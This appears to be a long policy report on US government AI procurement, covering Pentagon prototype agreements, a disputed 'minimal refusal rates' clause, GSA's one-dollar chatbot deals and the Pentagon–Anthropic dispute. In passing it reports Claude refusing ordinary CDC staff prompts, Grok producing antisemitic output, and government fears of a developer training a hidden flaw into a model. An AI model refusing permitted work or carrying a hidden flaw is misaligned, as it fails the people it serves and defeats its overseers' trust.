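*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) gives the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's reasons for the agreements. The office wanted to give the department wider experience of frontier AI and help the developers understand what the armed forces need. It also followed a "commercial-first approach", which means adapting products companies already sell instead of paying for new ones. These reasons don't explain why the office needed four companies instead of one or two.

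One good reason for the Pentagon to sign with four companies is that a better second choice strengthens the government's bargaining position. Paying $2 million to find out how well a rival model handles military work is a cheap way to get that second choice, especially when nobody can tell which company will lead in a year. The disadvantage is that the Pentagon had to brief, test and supervise four companies at once.

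Competition can also weaken a supplier's resistance to the government's terms. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google agreed quickly to the military's conditions. Some OpenAI employees thought their company should make its technology available too, to avoid giving xAI's Grok an advantage. A developer with no competitors could have expected the Pentagon to wait for its decision.

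xAI was the most controversial choice. As Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, recounts, Grok had recently produced racist and antisemitic comments after an update, and in one case had called itself "MechaHitler". Musk had also spent months cutting federal spending from inside the White House before falling out with President Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Asked about the award, the department told Fortune (2025) only that it was excited to work with xAI and the other companies. There was a respectable technical case for including xAI, whose Grok 4 had just overtaken OpenAI's and Google's models in the Artificial Analysis rankings. But a capability score says little about whether a model will behave predictably after its next update.

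Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the speed of all four awards. In comments the institute republished, she said that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office presented the speed as an achievement. Speed is easier to defend for a prototype, since trying out a tool is one way to find its faults, than for a tool that troops are about to rely on.

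### How a prototype agreement works

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this type of agreement as a flexible but binding way to fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern ordinary contracts. Congress first gave NASA the power to make such agreements in 1958. It later gave the Pentagon a similar power, partly to attract companies that did not want to set up special accounting systems for one customer.

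The law defines a prototype broadly enough to include a new military application of a commercial product, so an existing chatbot can qualify. It also sets conditions on who takes part, which are usually met by giving a significant role to a "nontraditional" defence contractor, a company that has not recently done Pentagon work under the government's full cost accounting rules. A very large company can qualify if it mostly sells commercial products. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and Google, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013*, list both agreements as having significant nontraditional participation and as exempt from the cost accounting rules.

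Most of the remaining terms are open to negotiation. In an ordinary contract, standard clauses settle many questions about audits, ownership of inventions, disputes and termination, but here the two sides can write their own. They can decide who owns a version of a model adapted to military data, whether the developer may train on that data, how quickly it must supply new models, and what the customer may not do with them. For the July awards, the Pentagon also agreed to pay fixed amounts instead of reimbursing each company's costs.

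The most valuable feature of such an agreement may be that it can lead to a production contract without another competition. The Pentagon can award one if it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, and the law does not limit the contract to the size of the prototype agreement. HigherGov lists the agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as competitively awarded through a solicitation for proposals, but does not give the number of bidders. A company that did well with its first $2 million could therefore receive a much larger order that developers outside the programme would have no chance to bid for.

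Officials have to plan for a production award from the start, as a 2018 dispute over cloud computing showed. The Army had awarded REAN Cloud a production agreement worth up to $950 million after a small prototype project. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, upheld a protest by Oracle because the prototype agreement had not provided for a production award and REAN had not finished the prototype work.

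With four prototype agreements, the Pentagon can award a production contract without a new competition and still bargain with competing companies. This is better for the government than the usual path from one prototype to one production contract, but it does less to protect the public's interest in the terms. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls the result "regulation by contract," in which officials and companies negotiate the rules for military AI instead of Congress setting them in law. Other transaction agreements take this further than ordinary contracts because fewer of their terms come from published regulations.

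### What the companies promised

The public learned little about the work in 2025. insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025) relayed OpenAI's description, which emphasised health care for service members, data on military purchases and defence against cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would adapt prototypes to Pentagon data and help anticipate how adversaries might use AI. Both companies' accounts were accurate but incomplete, with little about combat.

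Much more about the agreements became public on 8 September 2026. The Intercept, a news site that often criticises the military, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the documents' contents.

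All four agreements cover prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon may give the companies its plans for adopting AI, briefings on operations and threats, and test data drawn from military tasks. In return, the companies comment on the plans and brief officials on how their models perform and what future ones may do. Company engineers and policy staff also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide how to respond.

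This access may be worth more to a developer than the initial $2 million, because the developer learns what a very large customer intends to buy and can influence the plan before any purchase. Ordinary procurement rules often stop a contractor that helps write a specification from supplying the product, because it could write the specification to suit itself. Having four competing advisers makes it harder for any one of them to steer the Pentagon towards its own model, but it doesn't protect against advice that would benefit all four, such as to use more frontier AI.

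The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. The reason given in the contracts is that frontier laboratories have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what is coming next. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress dangers that suited them, such as an AI arms race. She would rely on independent assessments. The Pentagon could use both. Only a developer can warn it about a model that no one else has seen, but that warning is a poor substitute for an outside test when officials decide whether to use the model.

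Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI in warfare, drew a harsher conclusion, telling The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She pointed out that the contracts mention "autonomous systems", although Anthropic and OpenAI have since described autonomous weapons as a red line. The contracts show a much closer partnership than the 2025 announcements suggested, but not that either company broke its own rule, because an autonomous system can be a supply drone or a program that repairs computer networks. The descriptions of the later tasks might settle the question, but the government has redacted them.

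### Amendments and embedded engineers

The Pentagon added tasks to the agreements during the work. It withheld the task descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. Both are ordinary reasons for redacting a defence contract, and an enemy could learn something from a list of the military's AI tools. But the redactions make it impossible to tell how far the programme moved from experiments towards operations. The Pentagon itself may also lack the data it needs to check a proprietary system's performance, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York.

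OpenAI's amendment, dated 27 February 2026, accompanied its agreement to work on classified networks. The amendment provides for OpenAI to place engineers within the military to help staff set up and use its models. These engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each part of the world.

Embedded engineers can make a model much more useful because they know its weaknesses and can adapt it to the work at hand. They also make it harder to switch developers, since a rival's engineers would have to learn the same routines from scratch. OpenAI has said that having cleared staff "in the loop" also makes its red lines easier to enforce. How much of a safeguard they provide depends on whether they can report a forbidden use to the company and have the service suspended, or can only advise the unit's commander.

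The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", which might explain their powers. The government redacted all of it.

The four agreements have the same ceiling, the same initial payment and many tasks in common. They differ in the following ways on the public record:

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | July 2025 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
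| Latest recorded end date | July 2027 | July 2027 | June 2027 | July 2026 |
| Tasks The Intercept links to the company by name | None | Seminars on responsible AI, briefings on adversaries' use of AI | Engineers within military commands | None |
| Released papers on classified networks | No | No | Yes | No |
| Oversight section in released papers | Not reported | None | Yes, fully redacted | None |

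Some of these differences may not be real. The official notice lists July 2026 as the estimated completion date for Anthropic and Google too, so xAI's earlier date may only reflect an older record. The Intercept chose Google's seminars as an example, and other companies may have promised the same. The missing oversight sections are the easiest to misread, because Google and xAI may have unpublished ones. OpenAI's appeared only in an amendment on classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' papers on those networks when it published.

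### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One document caused a separate dispute. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's third amendment, P00003, included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

Developers train their models to decline some requests, and often add separate software that blocks others. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Some refusals are mistakes, which are a particular nuisance in military work because an analyst who asks how a militia builds its bombs may use the same words as someone who wants to build one. Suppose a model declines 30 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 3 per cent, and 25 of those refusals are mistakes of this kind. Correcting all 25 would lower the rate to 0.5 per cent, and the model would still decline the five requests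 it was meant to decline. To lower the rate further, the developer would have to remove refusals it intended.

"Minimal" could be read two ways. The Pentagon may have wanted a tool that would answer routine military questions, which is a reasonable thing to ask of a supplier. Critics worry that it wanted to remove a safeguard that works even when nobody is checking compliance with the contract, since a refusal stops the model from helping even if the user ignores the contract's restrictions. This safeguard matters most on a classified network, where the developer may be unable to see what users ask. It also matters to a company that has accepted broad contract terms and is counting on the model's training to prevent certain uses.

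OpenAI said it had never agreed to such language. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also said the final contract did not contain the phrase. This fits OpenAI's announcement of its classified agreement, which said the company was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work.

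Some evidence casts doubt on this account. The Intercept asked only for final, signed documents, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A separate form shows that OpenAI and the government agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February. When Biddle asked whether the version with the phrase was the final one, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was. Hours later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told him to disregard that answer because the department needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in what the government had released.

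The signed form proves that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not that it accepted the version containing the phrase, because a draft and a final version can carry the same number. The lawyer may have assumed that the Pentagon had sent what the court case required. A mistaken release seems at least as likely as a false denial, particularly since OpenAI would be taking a large risk by denying something the government could later publish. The Pentagon could settle the dispute by releasing the signed amendment with that passage visible.

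Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause. By early 2026, the Pentagon was seeking to limit both what its suppliers' contracts forbade and what their models would refuse to do. If OpenAI did get the wording removed, then a developer could still reject a term and keep its agreement.

### Claude's head start on classified networks

The four companies received awards on equal terms, but Anthropic already had a position in government that the others lacked. Palantir had built Claude into software that defence and intelligence agencies used on classified networks. Agencies were also running Claude Gov on Amazon's infrastructure. The week before the award, Anthropic had announced that Lawrence Livermore would open Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff.

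Claude had a lead in classified work, but it was not the only model available. Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024. Claude's advantage was its connection, through Palantir, to analysts' maps, reports and databases, which made it more useful for daily work than a model that was only installed on an approved server. OpenAI later said it had held back from a contract for classified deployment because it did not think its safeguards were ready, so its later start was partly its own choice.

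Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so to serve them a company needs clearances and must also install its model in an approved data centre and persuade security officials that the model will not leak secrets. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months. A rival that began vetting on the day of the July 2025 awards and took as long would have finished in January 2027, six months after the Pentagon's original estimated completion date for the prototypes.

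The prototype money did not itself shorten that wait, and the Pentagon did not need the prototype agreements to use the models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said in its July announcement that staff could already reach many of them through an Army service run by Ask Sage and through existing data platforms such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. A developer's importance to the Pentagon depended more on its place in those systems than on the $200 million ceiling of its agreement.

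The Pentagon had four suppliers for unclassified work that it could compare and replace fairly easily, but it relied heavily on Anthropic for classified work, where the alternative was whatever other model it could get running in time. This reliance made Anthropic's restrictions more important, because they applied to the model that the military was using for some of its most sensitive tasks. An identical rule in xAI's contract would have had little effect on the Pentagon in 2025.

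Anthropic's advantage lasted only as long as the other companies were not on the classified networks, and the Pentagon controlled much of the approval process. By September 2026, the Pentagon had deployed tools on its classified networks that grew out of the prototype agreements, well before an 18-month review starting in July 2025 would have ended. It began expanding onto those networks in early 2026, while it was still negotiating with Anthropic over the terms for classified use, and the talks broke down within weeks.

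## One-dollar chatbots for federal agencies, and the prices that followed

In August 2025, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced its prototype agreements, the General Services Administration (GSA) began offering chatbots from the same developers to the whole federal government for a dollar or less. It negotiated the prices through OneGov, its programme of government-wide agreements with technology companies. Critics warned that agencies would pay more later, once their staff relied on the tools. That warning would first be tested when the offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ended, and all three were due to expire on 30 September 2026.

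### What GSA negotiates and what agencies still have to do

Agencies have traditionally bought software separately through resellers, so two departments could get different terms for the same product. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said this reduced the government's bargaining power, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Under OneGov, GSA negotiates a single price with the manufacturer for all agencies.

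Agencies that choose to buy at that price can order through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of products from vendors GSA has already approved. OpenAI's dollar offer did not need a new contract. According to the Government Accountability Office's decision in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the reseller Carahsoft had listed ChatGPT Enterprise since June 2024, and GSA changed the price on Carahsoft's list.

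An agency must also make sure the product is secure. Cloud services must have authorisation from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), or at least have applied for it. An agency official then grants an "authority to operate", a formal decision to accept the risk of using the product with the agency's data. GSA's *Buy SI*, a guide for purchasing officers (SI is short for "super intelligence", GSA's current name for AI), suggests building on another agency's authority where one exists. It also recommends starting with a small group of users and deciding what data they may enter.

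This work can easily cost an agency more than the chatbot did, and FedRAMP does less of it than its name implies. ProPublica found that the programme has very few staff and relies on outside assessors whom the software companies pay. Former employees called it a rubber stamp. GSA replied that its oversight had become stronger, and that FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions. An agency with a small security team may struggle to make much use of that information.

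### The offers of 2025

OpenAI made the first dollar offer on 6 August 2025, and Anthropic matched it six days later. Google and xAI then went lower still.

| Company | Price | Original term | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | One year | Unlimited use of advanced models for 60 days |
| Anthropic | $1 | To 10 August 2026 | Open to Congress and the courts as well as agencies |
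| Google | $0.47 per agency | One year | Came with 20% off Google's own cloud services |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Higher usage limits required an upgrade |

Anthropic charged a token $1, but accounts differ on whether that was per agency (Bell, 2025, *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*) or per user (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

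The offers were less generous than they looked. OpenAI offered unlimited use of its most capable models for only 60 days, MeriTalk reported at the time, so staff could not count on it for the rest of the year. To get the version of Grok that xAI had aligned with FedRAMP's security standards, agencies had to upgrade, according to the Dallas Express (2025), so the 42-cent offer was of little use to an office handling sensitive records.

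The biggest omission was programmatic access, which lets an agency's own software send text to a model and act on the reply. ChatGPT Enterprise and its Claude equivalent are applications that people type into. OpenAI and Anthropic sell programmatic access separately and charge for it by the token. A claims officer could use a one-dollar chatbot to draft a letter, but an agency that wanted a model to sort 100,000 claims overnight had to pay the token charges.

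### Why a company would sell at a loss

Developers were certain to lose money on these offers because they have to pay for chips and electricity each time a model answers a question. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access. At a dollar each, 120 orders bring in $120. Before the offer, ChatGPT Enterprise had cost the government $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

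Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025) reported that Anthropic described the deal as "removing cost barriers" for the government. That is compatible with a commercial motive. An agency can't easily tell whether a chatbot is worth $191 a head until its staff have tried one. By then, the staff will have projects saved in it and know which instructions work, and the agency's security officials will have approved it. A rival has to persuade the agency to repeat all that. Shadid's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* compares the strategy to that of Palantir and SpaceX, which used cheap pilot projects to win long federal contracts.

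The strategy can pay off without any later overcharging. Suppose a supplier spends an average of $40 per employee during the free year, then earns $20 a year in profit from each employee who keeps using the product. It recovers its loss in two years if everyone stays, or four if half do. Free trials of ordinary software work the same way, and customers rarely object to them.

Federal procurement rules address a worse version, called "buying-in", in which a company bids below its costs and expects to recover the loss through overpriced follow-on work. One protection is to fix the prices for later years in the first contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, argued in a March 2026 paper that the OneGov offers left agencies exposed, because they would face the real costs after they had lost the ability to bargain. The reseller's page for Google's offer stated only that agencies would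 have to renew "at a per user price". OpenAI's stated that the price would depend on the number of users.

Microsoft set a recent precedent when it gave federal agencies a free security upgrade after a series of foreign cyberattacks in the early 2020s. ProPublica found that when the trial ended, agencies had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees, because switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly. A former salesperson told ProPublica that the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft says its sole aim was to answer an urgent government request. The comparison probably overstates the risk of lock-in with chatbots, which should be easier to replace than a security system that protects every account and device in an agency.

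### A rival's protest

Ask Sage, which sells agencies a platform for using AI models, protested against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers in August 2025 and then against Google's. It argued that the prices were commercially unreasonable, that the offers avoided proper competition and risked locking agencies in, and that some products lacked the necessary security approvals, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) and Bell. Ask Sage had an interest in the outcome, since it could hardly compete with a one-dollar price. But if nominal prices drive out independent platforms that offer several companies' models, agencies lose one of their protections against lock-in.

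In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office dismissed the protest over ChatGPT without considering its merits, because GSA had modified an existing contract and the office does not normally review modifications. It makes an exception for modifications that go beyond the original contract's scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder for that contract can raise that argument, and Ask Sage was only one of Carahsoft's suppliers. As a result, no one has ruled on whether the one-dollar price was lawful.

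### What replaced the dollar offers

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI and GSA announced a new agreement that runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. Agencies pay half the standard price for the tokens they use. GSA (2026) said there is no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) adds that the company waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and extended the terms to state, local and tribal governments.

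Anthropic first extended its dollar offer to the end of October. Four days before it expired, GSA announced a 40 per cent discount on tokens, again with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported. It lasts until January 2029. (GSA had removed Anthropic from the federal schedule during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and later restored it.)

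Google kept its price at 47 cents, extending the offer to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). xAI's offer runs until March 2027.

The critics were right that the dollar prices would not last. GSA official Birgit Smeltzer had also said in August that prices "will eventually increase", according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B*. But agencies then got a large discount, whereas lock-in should have led them to pay more than other customers, and Google went on charging almost nothing. Wilkinson notes that charging by use has rapidly replaced charging by user among private companies, so that change was not a penalty reserved for the government.

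Google's motives are less clear. Its models had ranked behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's for much of 2026, so it had more reason to accept a loss to keep its federal users, and its parent company could easily afford one. The short extensions may also mean only that negotiations were unfinished.

A percentage discount protects agencies less than a fixed price does, because the developer still sets the list price. It can also charge more for a new model, or release one that uses more tokens to do the same job. Even with 40 per cent off, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about two and a half times as much per task on the Artificial Analysis index as Google's Gemini 4 Neon at full price.

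### The bill for an imaginary agency

Suppose 7,000 of an agency's 10,000 employees use ChatGPT. That share is realistic for an enthusiastic agency. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment, use at least one language model. The example assumes a standard price of $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes, and 230 working days a year.

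A light user asks 20 questions a day, and for each one the model reads 1,500 tokens and writes 500. One user in ten is a heavy user, such as a programmer, who gives the model long tasks in which it rereads the same files many times. For each heavy user, the model reads 5 million tokens a day and writes 100,000.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6,300 | 700 | 7,000 |
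| Tokens per person per year | 9.2 million | 1,173 million | |
| Standard price per person | $92 | $6,325 | |
| Price per person after 50% discount | $46 | $3,162.50 | |
| Annual bill | $289,800 | $2,213,750 | $2,503,550 |

The agency's bill rises from $1 to about $2.5 million, and a tenth of its users account for 88 per cent of the new total. A private company with the same usage would pay about $6.3 million, including $1.26 million in licence fees. At the same standard prices, Anthropic's smaller discount would bring the agency's bill to $3 million.

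Before the dollar offer, licences for 7,000 people would have cost $1.34 million. If every user were light, paying by the token would cost $322,000, about a quarter of that. If the number of heavy users doubled to 1,400, the bill would be $4.7 million, with no increase in the total number of ChatGPT users. The assumptions about heavy users affect the bill far more than the discount does, and an agency moving from a flat price has little experience to base them on.

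Wilkinson cites a similar warning from the research firm Forrester that a few power users can account for a disproportionate share of costs. This is a particular problem for the government, because federal law forbids officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. An agency that used up its AI budget by June would have to take money from something else or cut off its staff until October. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits, and OpenAI has promised to supply spending controls and usage estimates. But OpenAI's new terms were announced only three weeks before the start of the fiscal year in which agencies would have to pay.

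### Whether the government saved $1.7 billion

GSA says OneGov has saved the government about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI agreements that gave roughly 3.5 million employees access to AI tools. The reported AI savings work out to about $400 per employee.

The $400 is hard to reconcile with what the government used to pay. At the old price of $191, a ChatGPT licence for all 3.5 million employees would have cost $669 million, less than half the claimed saving. GSA did not explain the calculation in its announcements. It may have counted several products for each employee, or used a higher commercial price. Ask Sage put the usual price of such tools at $20 to $35 per user per month, or $240 to $420 a year. Licences for all employees at a price near the top of that range would cost about as much as the claimed saving. MeriTalk reported that GSA's inspector general planned to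 audit whether OneGov measures its savings accurately in the 2026 financial year.

The saving depends more on how many licences agencies would have bought without the offer than on which price GSA used. If they would have bought ChatGPT at $191 each for a tenth of their employees, the offer saved them $67 million, or $334 million if they would have bought it for half. The Brookings Institution's count of federal AI contracts found obligations of about $2.9 billion a year for AI of every kind. For the offer to have saved $1.4 billion, agencies would otherwise have had to increase that total by nearly half just to buy chatbots.

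Employees who would not otherwise have had a licence still benefited. If a chatbot is worth $50 a year to an agency that would not have paid $191 for it, the agency gains $50, not $191, and has no extra money to spend on anything else. In GSA's defence, purchasing departments commonly measure savings against an earlier or published price, and Smeltzer pointed out that the total leaves out agencies that used OneGov prices to negotiate their own contracts. The $1.4 billion is better understood as an estimate of the discount's value at full price than as money the Treasury still has.

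### How easily agencies could leave

Tillipman worries mainly about habit. Most people keep the tool they have because switching is a nuisance, and she said she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account. She also warned that the bargaining power agencies had during the promotion "will not survive renewal". FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An agency that withdrew a chatbot to save money might find its staff using another one without permission.

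But agencies have more to fear from staff who know only one product than from staff who use AI a great deal. In the earlier bargaining example, the best model was worth 100 to the government, its rival was worth 85, and switching cost 10, so the price was 12.5. If staff come to rely on chatbots so much that the two models are worth 150 and 135, the price is still 12.5, because the rival's value has risen by the same amount. If staff instead get so used to one product that the cost of switching doubles to 20, the price rises to 17.5.

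The Office of Personnel Management tries to prevent this by giving its staff ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok and Claude. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wants them to be able to switch to the best tool as the leading models change, so that "vendors can compete for our business every day". The new agreements make switching cheaper, since an agency that stops using a model stops paying for it. The approach works only if agencies compare suppliers, but the Department of Health and Human Services gave Anthropic an award without competition, according to a FedScoop headline published alongside Wilkinson's report.

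Paying by the token makes it easier for agencies to build models into their own systems, but doing so will probably make it harder for them to change suppliers. Staff at the Office of Personnel Management have used AI to build dashboards and rewrite the software that its retirement call centres use. Those programs should keep working whichever chatbot the office buys next. An agency whose system sends every new benefit claim to a model, however, would have to rework that system to change suppliers. The half-price tokens may therefore lock agencies in more firmly than the dollar chatbots did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's discounts end within about a month of each other, around the beginning of 2029. GSA will then have a chance to make the two companies bid against each other, if agencies can still switch between them.

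## The Pentagon's failed negotiation with Anthropic and the court rulings on it

In the autumn of 2025, while civilian agencies were trying Claude for a dollar, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing how to add it to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for using commercial AI models on unclassified work. The talks failed at the end of February 2026 over two use restrictions. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

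### The two restrictions

Anthropic already had a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon asked the company to drop the remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the negotiators' emails, the company insisted on keeping two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

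The appeals court's ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target by itself, determines that the conditions for an attack exist, and launches the strike. In a public statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic described the exception as covering "fully autonomous weapons", so the company presumably did not mean to stop Claude from helping a person who then decides whether to fire.

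The surveillance restriction protected only Americans. US agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. Turning millions of these records into profiles of individuals used to take many analysts, but a language model can do much of that work cheaply. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI had changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

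Both restrictions mattered only for lawful uses. No US statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its own directives. A contract term would have stayed in force after such a change, so Anthropic valued it more and the Pentagon objected to it more.

### From the first talks to the ultimatum

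Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. He met Anthropic's leaders on 4 December 2025, and for the next three months he and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, emailed each other draft contract language. Michael later said that Anthropic had told him at the December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Michael took this to mean that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations, while the District Court treated it as an offer to make exceptions.

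On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. That section of his memorandum was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could not easily accept Anthropic's restrictions without an exception to Hegseth's policy.

In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. That month he also published a long essay calling for hard limits on democracies' use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. By then newspapers were reporting both sides' positions from unnamed sources, and both negotiators complained about this in their emails.

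Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and never suggested that it was insecure. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

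The District Court thought these threats contradicted each other, but they can be reconciled. An unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that can't do without its product, and Hegseth could have believed that Claude was essential if unrestricted and dangerous otherwise. But that belief would concern the contract's terms and would not support a suspicion that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

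Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the formal finding

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial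 activity with it.

Several agencies moved quickly to stop using Anthropic's products, though none of them had made its own finding that Claude was dangerous. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies. Internal messages at the State Department passed on instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within days, the Treasury announced that it was dropping Claude, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

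The Pentagon produced its justification after the announcement. On 2 March, Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum assessing the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Anthropic received a letter about the finding on 4 March but did not get the finding itself until 19 March, according to its appeals court brief (Anthropic 2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days. The District Court dates this order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court dates it to 6 March.

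On the morning of 4 March, the day after the finding, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email makes sense as bargaining, because a negotiator can offer to withdraw a penalty, and Michael may have hoped that Anthropic would give in once it had seen this one. It makes much less sense if officials really believed that the company might poison its software. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic filed its two lawsuits on 9 March.

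### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide military policy. The District Court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the department as claiming that it "must be the one to decide" what its AI tools can safely do. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto". The usual reply, that the government can choose another supplier, was weaker in early 2026 because the Pentagon relied so heavily on Claude for classified work. However, the military had used Claude under these restrictions for two years. In that time it had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, outside the contract talks, had only praised the company.

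The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail during an operation. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch the model off or change its behaviour during combat. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has installed a model on its own systems, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to pass the government's tests before it replaces the old one. Government lawyers stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might train a hidden flaw into a future version.

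A model can also fail without any plot if its training makes it refuse a request. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Tests should catch many such refusals, but they can't cover every request a soldier might make. The best objection to singling out Anthropic for this risk is that other developers' models also refuse requests. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so it had to argue that Anthropic was less trustworthy than its competitors.

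The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because the company's terms created uncertainty. Someone has to decide, for example, what counts as "mass" surveillance. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or the model's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the company had taken no action to stop it.

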